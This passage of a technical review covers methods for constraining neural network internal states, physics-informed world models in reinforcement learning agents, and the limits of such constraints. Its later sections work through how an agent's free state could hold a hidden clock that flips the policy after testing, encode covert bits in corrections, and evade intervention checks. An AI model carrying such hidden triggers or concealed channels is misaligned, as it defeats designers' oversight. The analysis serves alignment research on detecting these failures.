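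If the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model correctly describes the effect of every swap on the network. Training on a sample of pairs can't establish this for the other pairs. Geiger and colleagues therefore measure swap accuracy, the share of test swaps that have the predicted effect.

In the first full experiment, each image contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. The training images omit certain digits in certain positions, and the test images include those combinations.

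| Training | Correct answers, test (%) | Swap accuracy, test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Also predict each digit from its assigned units | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| New images made by exchanging digits | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Swaps within one position | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| The same, plus predicting each digit | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Making the digits easier to decode did not help by itself, and swaps within one position barely helped. Most of the gain came from moving digits between positions, which exposes the network to combinations missing from the training images. Swapping digits in the images worked nearly as well, so this test is only weak evidence that the network needs internal swaps.

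In the second test, Geiger and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, to follow written commands on a grid. They assigned half of its initial hidden state to the horizontal distance from the target and the other half to the vertical distance. Training with swaps and an extra loss for predicting these variables raised accuracy from 42% to 75% on new combinations of size and shape, but only from 6% to 26% on action sequences longer than those in training.

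The third test is the best evidence that the swap loss changes how a network computes its answers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training on extra examples produced perfect answers but very low swap accuracy, while training with swaps brought both answer accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100%.

How well the method works depends on which units the designer assigns to each variable. In the sentence task, units in the first few layers gave worse results than units from layer 6 onwards, while in the digit task, units close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different assignments can give different results.

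## Constraining the internal state of an agent

An agent acts on its surroundings, so its internal state has to support choices as well as predictions. Three parts of an agent are easy to confuse: the world model, which predicts what will happen; the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions; and the goals, which are the outcomes the agent pursues. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines the world model as an internal model of the environment's hidden state, of how that state produces observations, and of how it changes in response to actions.

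Attaching a motor to the mass on a spring gives a small agent. The motor applies a force x:

q′ = p, p′ = −q + x

These equations are the world model. With the policy x = −p, the motor pushes against the motion and the mass comes to rest, while with x = p, it pushes with the motion and the swings keep growing. Both policies can use the same world model because the equations give the effect of any force but don't determine which force to apply.

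### Which parts have known equations

Designers often know equations for the world model because it describes a physical system. They sometimes know the policy too, as when an engineer has already written the controller, but then little is left to train.

Goals are harder to constrain. One possible law is that a goal should stay constant until someone changes it. If g is the part of the hidden state that holds the goal, this gives g(n+1) = g(n), with the instruction as the initial condition. Any constant satisfies this equation, so the constraint preserves the intended goal only if the starting value is right and the designer knows which units hold the goal. A designer can label hidden states with a measured displacement, but no sensor measures a trained agent's goals.

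Reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, already uses another equation. The value V of a state is the total reward that the agent expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less. It obeys the Bellman equation, which for predictable transitions is

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. Many agents include a critic, a network that estimates V, and training penalises the squared residual of this equation. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, V is 10. If the reward doubles, V becomes 20 and the residual is still zero. The equation determines how values follow from rewards, but someone still has to choose the rewards.

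### The internal model principle

Even without a constraint in the loss, good performance can force part of a controller's state to follow a particular equation. Suppose an unknown outside force d also acts on the mass:

p′ = −q + d + x

The controller receives only the displacement q and has to hold it at zero. Once q stays at zero, the controller's input is zero, but the motor still has to supply x = −d. If d is constant, the controller's state must store that constant. If d = cos 2t, the controller must keep producing −cos 2t with zero input, so its state must contain an oscillator of the same frequency.

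This is the internal model principle from control theory, which constrains the controller's internals only under strict conditions. A controller that could measure d directly would not need a copy of it. The oscillator can appear in any coordinates, and the controller needs a copy of only the outside force. The principle also does not determine the controller's goal, because a controller that holds the mass at q = 1 needs the same oscillator.

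More abstract versions of the principle imply less. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, summarises one of them. If two systems evolve together and one of them runs autonomously, the two match at some level of detail, and this match counts as a model. Two clocks running side by side fit this description, although neither controls the other. A reader asked whether the theorem assumes its own conclusion and was told that it broadly does, but that its proponents believe the assumptions hold naturally for working controllers.

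Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that such definitions are far too permissive because they also apply to systems that use no internal model. He holds that a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions.

### General agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) avoids that problem by defining a world model through its predictions, as an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The paper proves that anyone who can give an agent enough different goals can recover such an estimate from its choices.

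Suppose a robot presses a stiff button that works with probability 0.8. A researcher offers the robot a choice between two tasks. It can pull lever A and then succeed on at most k of 10 presses, or pull lever B and then succeed on more than k. A robot that maximises its chance of success picks whichever is more likely:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
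|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Lever B |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Lever A |

The researcher can tell from the robot's choices alone that the middle of the distribution is at 8 successes, because the choices switch between k = 7 and k = 8. This suggests a probability of about 0.8.

In general, suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n successive parts, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

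√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, this is about 0.053. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. For agents that choose at random, its bound requires δ to be below 0.5 and gives about 0.079 in the same example. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller family of goals is enough.

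The result has limits. Richens and colleagues proved that we can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step. Even a far-sighted agent can make large relative errors about rare events.

The theorem also concerns only what can be inferred from the policy's choices, so the method would recover the same probabilities if the network stored the same model in other coordinates. A designer who trains a general agent can therefore expect it to contain a world model without adding a physics loss. The loss or the architecture can give that model a known location, known units and a known form.

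The method of Richens and colleagues infers a world model from a policy and its goals. They compare this with the older problems of planning, which finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. A world model by itself therefore doesn't determine the goal.

### Known physics in a learned simulator

*Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (Liu and Wang, 2021), an early attempt to give an agent known equations, applied them to its world model. The agent's policy learned from both real experience and experience generated by this model, an approach known as Dyna. The model's loss combined prediction errors with the residuals of the equations. For systems that extend through space, the model was an LSTM with an encoder and decoder, and the residuals applied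 to the physical states it predicted, not to its hidden state.

The main benefit was that the agent needed less real experience. The table gives the number of real steps it needed, as a percentage of what each alternative needed to reach the same performance.

| Task | Compared with a simulator trained only on data | Compared with no simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 45.2% | 9.7% |
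| Controlling Burgers' equation | 65% | 46.7% |
| Calming the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | – | 30.2% |

In the chaotic task, the simulator trained only on data never became accurate enough to use, so its agent had to learn from real experience alone.

On the pendulum swing-up task, the simulator with physics showed no clear gain over the data-only simulator. The data-only simulator had the lower average error on familiar states, while the one with physics did better on unfamiliar ones. Liu and Wang suggest that the pendulum is easy to learn. They also point out that the environment caps the angular velocity at 8, which makes the known equation wrong whenever the cap applies.

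The policy read the physical state of the environment. The equations affected it only through the simulated experience used in training.

### FlowReg: following a learned equation

*Flowing Through States* (Ghanem and Finkbeiner, ICLR 2026) constrains a vector that the policy takes directly as input. Its method, FlowReg, starts with an ordinary game-playing agent. A convolutional network turns the game's recent frames into a vector of 512 numbers, called an embedding, which the policy uses to choose an action.

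FlowReg adds a neural ODE during training. For a sequence of game states s₀, s₁, and so on, the solver starts from the agent's own embedding of s₀ and follows a learned equation:

ĥ(0) = h(s₀), ĥ′ = f(ĥ)

L_flow = (1/N) × sum over the N states of |h(s_i) − ĥ(τ_i)|²

L = L_task + λ L_flow

Here τ_i is the time assigned to state i, L_task is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and λ was 1 on the Atari games. Training adjusts both the embeddings and f to fit each other. After training, the agent runs without the neural ODE.

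This is a soft constraint with neither known dynamics nor a known initial condition. The function f is learned, and the network computes the initial state from the first frames. The loss does not include the game's rules. The embedding network also carries no state from step to step, so the constraint makes successive embeddings resemble a trajectory but does not guarantee that they form one.

The learned equation has no input for the agent's actions. If the agent moves left from a certain screen in one game and right in another, the solver predicts the same path for both. The loss can reach zero only if both futures have the same embeddings. A constant embedding with f = 0 would also make this loss zero, and only the task loss penalizes that solution.

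Ghanem and Finkbeiner report that adding the method to A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together, still increased rewards on all 11 Atari games they tried. The table shows results for four of the games, with the spread between training runs.

| Game | A2C | A2C with FlowReg |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 4,374 ± 958 | 8,306 ± 1,753 |
| Breakout | 19.4 ± 1.9 | 24.0 ± 0.8 |
| Beamrider | 961 ± 748 | 1,593 ± 962 |
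| Riverraid | 1,862 ± 2,400 | 2,948 ± 2,799 |

The gains on Qbert and Breakout are clear, but on the other two games the runs varied so much that the averages are weak evidence. The paper gives both 5 and 10 as the number of runs. Training with FlowReg took 0.5% to 19% longer. With PPO, another standard algorithm, FlowReg helped on two simple gridworlds, *FourRooms* and *Dynamic-Obstacles*, and made no difference on *DoorKey*, which both agents practically solved.

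Ghanem and Finkbeiner also report much smoother paths through the embedding space, but their measures depend on the scale of the embeddings as well as the smoothness of the paths. On Qbert, the average distance between successive embeddings fell by a factor of 8.2, and a measure of sudden changes in direction and speed fell by a factor of 69. The second measure's reported values are so large that they must be averages of squared distances, so dividing every embedding by 8.2 would alone reduce it by a factor of 67. The paths may also be smoother, but one can't tell from these numbers.

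Paths that obey such an equation also cannot merge. Ghanem and Finkbeiner note that this could cause trouble in a maze where every route to the target passes through one opening.

### PH-Dreamer: a constraint that does not reach the state

Luan and Shi (2026), in *PH-Dreamer*, started from R2Dreamer, an agent that learns a recurrent world model from video and trains its policy on imagined futures. They split the recurrent state into a physical part and a part for everything else:

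h = [h_phys; h_env]

A learned projection turns h_phys into a small vector z. A separate module predicts the next z with port-Hamiltonian equations, which track stored energy, friction and outside forces. The energy function and all the matrices are learned, so the designer fixes only their general form. The loss compares the module's prediction with the next projected state:

L_PH = mean of |sg[z(n+1)] − ẑ(n+1)|²

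Luan and Shi also apply a stop-gradient to h_phys at both steps so that the module follows the existing features without disturbing them. As described, the physical loss therefore trains only the projection and the port-Hamiltonian module, and doesn't itself shape the recurrent state. The policy reads the whole recurrent state, including h_env, but does not read z.

PH-Dreamer's average return (total reward) over six simulated movement tasks was 789.2, compared with 762.5 for R2Dreamer. Both averages use only the best result from several training runs, which exaggerates typical performance. About 60% of the difference comes from one task, making a simulated cheetah run, where PH-Dreamer scored 798.6 and R2Dreamer scored 701.1. Luan and Shi themselves call the gains modest.

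They also report that the projected states occupy a volume 4.18% to 8.41% smaller. These percentages compare logarithms of volumes, so they depend on the choice of units. The loss also doesn't fix the scale of the projection, so a smaller volume may only result from smaller projection weights. At most, the result shows that the module learned a compact projection of part of the recurrent state, not that physics made the recurrent state itself more compact.

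Another component does affect behaviour. After the main training, Luan and Shi freeze the world model and fine-tune the policy, penalising actions that change the robot's estimated energy. They estimate the energy from joint angles supplied by the simulator. The table shows how the two components affected energy use, averaged over the tasks.

| Version | Energy use |
|---|---|
| R2Dreamer | 122.10 |
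| Only the port-Hamiltonian module on the recurrent state | 121.84 |
| Only the energy penalties | 117.52 |
| Both | 112.58 |

The module alone made almost no difference, as the stop-gradients would suggest. The further drop when both are present is harder to explain, but it could come from variation between runs or a training detail missing from the equations. Luan and Shi do not report returns for these versions, so the table doesn't show what caused the gain from 762.5 to 789.2.

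### Structured world models for robots

*Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (Chen, Zhan et al., 2026) builds the form of the dynamics into the world model itself. It converts a video model's latent state into learned positions and momenta, moves these forward in time using a learned energy function and a friction term, and converts them back with another network.

In simulation, this reduced the error in predicted acceleration from 10.97 to 9.24 over 30 steps, and the error in its rate of change from 14.14 to 11.40. The position error barely changed, from 6.217 to 6.212. With a larger video model, the average success rate rose from 97.8% to 98.7% on the LIBERO robot tasks and from 66.7% to 68.5% on the RoboCasa household tasks. Chen, Zhan and colleagues caution that the learned positions and momenta need not correspond to real physical quantities.

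Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LEON*, took the form of their update from mechanics, where control inputs enter the equations of motion linearly. Each prediction consists of eight small steps:

h_new = h + (1/8)[A(ξ)h + b(h, ξ)]

The coefficients ξ depend on the current state and the intended action, and determine how much each of a fixed set of learned matrices contributes to A. The network b models the dynamics that the matrices don't capture. As in the hybrid models, an unrestricted b can also model dynamics that A was meant to capture, though here A is learned too.

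Lu and colleagues put this update into two existing robot agents. VLA-JEPA's success rate on LIBERO rose by 1.1 percentage points, to 99.0%, and LaWAM's rose by 0.7 points, to 98.8%. On a harder version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, VLA-JEPA succeeded 83.45% of the time with LEON and 79.54% with a transformer in its place. The test runs for that comparison used one random seed. On a damped pendulum released with more energy than in training, LEON's prediction error was 84.7% lower than a transformer's just outside the training range and 75.0% lower further out.

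Lu and colleagues kept each agent's existing connection between prediction and action. In VLA-JEPA, the part that chooses actions never receives the predicted future, so prediction affects behaviour only by shaping shared features during training. In LaWAM, the part that chooses actions receives the prediction, the current visual features and information from a language model.

The table compares what each constraint covers with what the policy can read.

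| Agent | Origin of the equations | What the constraint covers | What the policy reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | Known physics | Physical states predicted by the simulator | The environment's physical state |
| FlowReg | Learned | The embedding | The same embedding |
| PH-Dreamer | Learned, with a fixed form | A projection of part of the recurrent state | The whole recurrent state |
| VLA-JEPA with LEON | Learned, with a fixed form | Predicted visual features | Features that exclude the prediction |
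| LaWAM with LEON | Learned, with a fixed form | Predicted visual features | The prediction, current features and language information |

### The free part of the state

Suppose a designer goes further and makes part of an agent's hidden state follow known equations exactly. Write the state as h = (z, w), where z is the constrained part and w is free:

z(n+1) = Φ(z(n), x(n))

w(n+1) = F(w(n), z(n), observation)

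x(n) = π(z(n), w(n))

Here Φ is the known update, F and π are learned, and x is the action. We can write any other agent in this form by putting its entire hidden state into w and having π ignore z and use that agent's policy. The new agent satisfies the constraint at every step and behaves exactly like the old one, so a zero residual gives no information about behaviour. Neither does a hard constraint on z, a perfect initial condition or an exact integrator.

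A readout can bypass reserved units in the same way. The problem matters more for an agent because the free part of its state can hold anything that influences its actions, including a plan or a condition for changing behaviour.

A small example shows how this could happen. The motorised mass starts from (q, p) = (1, 0), and its agent keeps the correct displacement and momentum in z. The free part w holds only a clock. The policy is x = −p until time 10 and x = p afterwards. At time 10 the mass is almost at rest, with (q, p) 0.006 from the origin, but by time 30 that distance is about 108. The state z obeys the known equations throughout, because they hold for any motor force.

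### Restricting what the policy can read

The most direct remedy is to let the policy read only z, so that x = π(z) and the clock can no longer affect the motor. The architecture must enforce this restriction, since training with a penalty could leave a small connection in place.

z can still carry unrelated information if a learned network corrects it using sensor readings, as in an observer, because the network could encode a signal in the corrections. Suppose the designer tolerates displacement errors of up to 0.01 in either direction, and the policy can detect differences of 0.0001. Each correction can then take about 200 distinguishable values, enough for more than 7 bits of unrelated information. A fixed correction rule, such as a Kalman filter with known settings, would prevent this. The agent could also store information outside itself, for example by leaving an object in a particular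 place and responding to it later.

Letting the policy read only the positions and velocities of known objects also prevents it from doing most of what people would want from it. A household robot, for example, has to remember its instructions and recognise objects for which nobody has equations. FlowReg's policy does read only the constrained vector, but that vector follows a learned equation with no fixed meaning, so it can hold whatever helps to earn rewards.

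A compromise is to keep the free part of the state small, which limits how much the agent can remember but not how it uses that memory. A clock that counts 100 steps needs 7 bits, so a free state of 3 bits would rule it out. But a single bit is enough to store which of two goals to pursue. An agent may not even need memory to change its behavior, since its policy could push against the motion when the displacement is below 2 and along with it above that.

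### Checking the policy with interventions

A researcher can also test which parts of the state affect the actions. She copies z from one run into another and checks that the action changes as it should, then copies w and checks that the action stays the same. Interchange intervention training can turn the same swaps into a loss.

These checks would expose an agent that ignores z, but they could still miss the clock's effect on the policy. If every test run lasts 8 time units, the policy is x = −p throughout, so swapping the momentum changes the force exactly as expected, and swapping clock readings changes nothing. To detect the clock's effect, the researcher would have to set the clock to a value above 10, which no test run has produced. In a large free state without labels, she wouldn't know which value to try.

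The checks also need a correct answer to compare with. When a researcher changes the momentum in a world model, the equations give the correct new prediction, but when she changes it in a policy, the correct new action depends on the goal. Raising the momentum should produce a stronger push against the motion if the goal is to bring a mass to rest, or a stronger push along with the motion if the goal is to make it swing higher. She therefore has to specify the agent's goal before she can test the policy.

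### Why the goal stays open

Constraints on the state's dynamics don't cover the policy's weights. Even if all these measures work perfectly, so that the agent has no free state, its policy reads only the true displacement and momentum, and every intervention has the effect that the designer's equations predict, the policy could still be either x = −p or x = p. The first stops the mass, and the second makes it swing ever more widely.

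Inferring the goal from the policy does not fully solve this either. An agent that always uses x = −p might have learned from a reward for standing still or from a reward for staying near q = 0. Without a steady push from the motor, the mass can only rest at q = 0, so its final position is consistent with both rewards. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour if someone moved the spring's resting point.

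A constrained state can still make an agent's goals easier to investigate. Suppose an agent keeps pushing a swinging mass in the direction it is already moving, although the designer wanted the mass to stop. The agent may have the wrong sign for the momentum, or training may have given it a policy that enlarges the swing. If the policy can read only the reserved momentum unit, and that unit holds the correct value, the designer can rule out the first explanation. Distinguishing mistaken beliefs from unwanted goals this way requires a state with known meaning, which neither FlowReg nor the robot models provide.

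### Work on alignment

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have taken up the theory described here. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* connects the principle to the agent-structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be organised like one internally. It also discusses selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of internal structure that training or evolution tends to favour. Richens and colleagues mention that an agent's world model could be used to predict the agent's behaviour where safety matters. All this work concerns what a capable agent must contain, and none of it prescribes how an agent's goals should evolve and then trains the agent to comply.

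As of October 2026, no published alignment research appears to make an agent's goals or planning state follow equations fixed in advance. No experiment appears to have tested whether constraining an agent's world model changes the goals it learns. The engineering studies measured rewards, task success, energy use and prediction errors.

The closest existing methods for planning come from research on neural networks that execute algorithms. For example, a designer could require a planner's state to follow breadth-first search and check each step against the correct list of places reached. This would constrain how the agent searches for a route, but the destination would still be an input, and a policy with access to other information could ignore the route.
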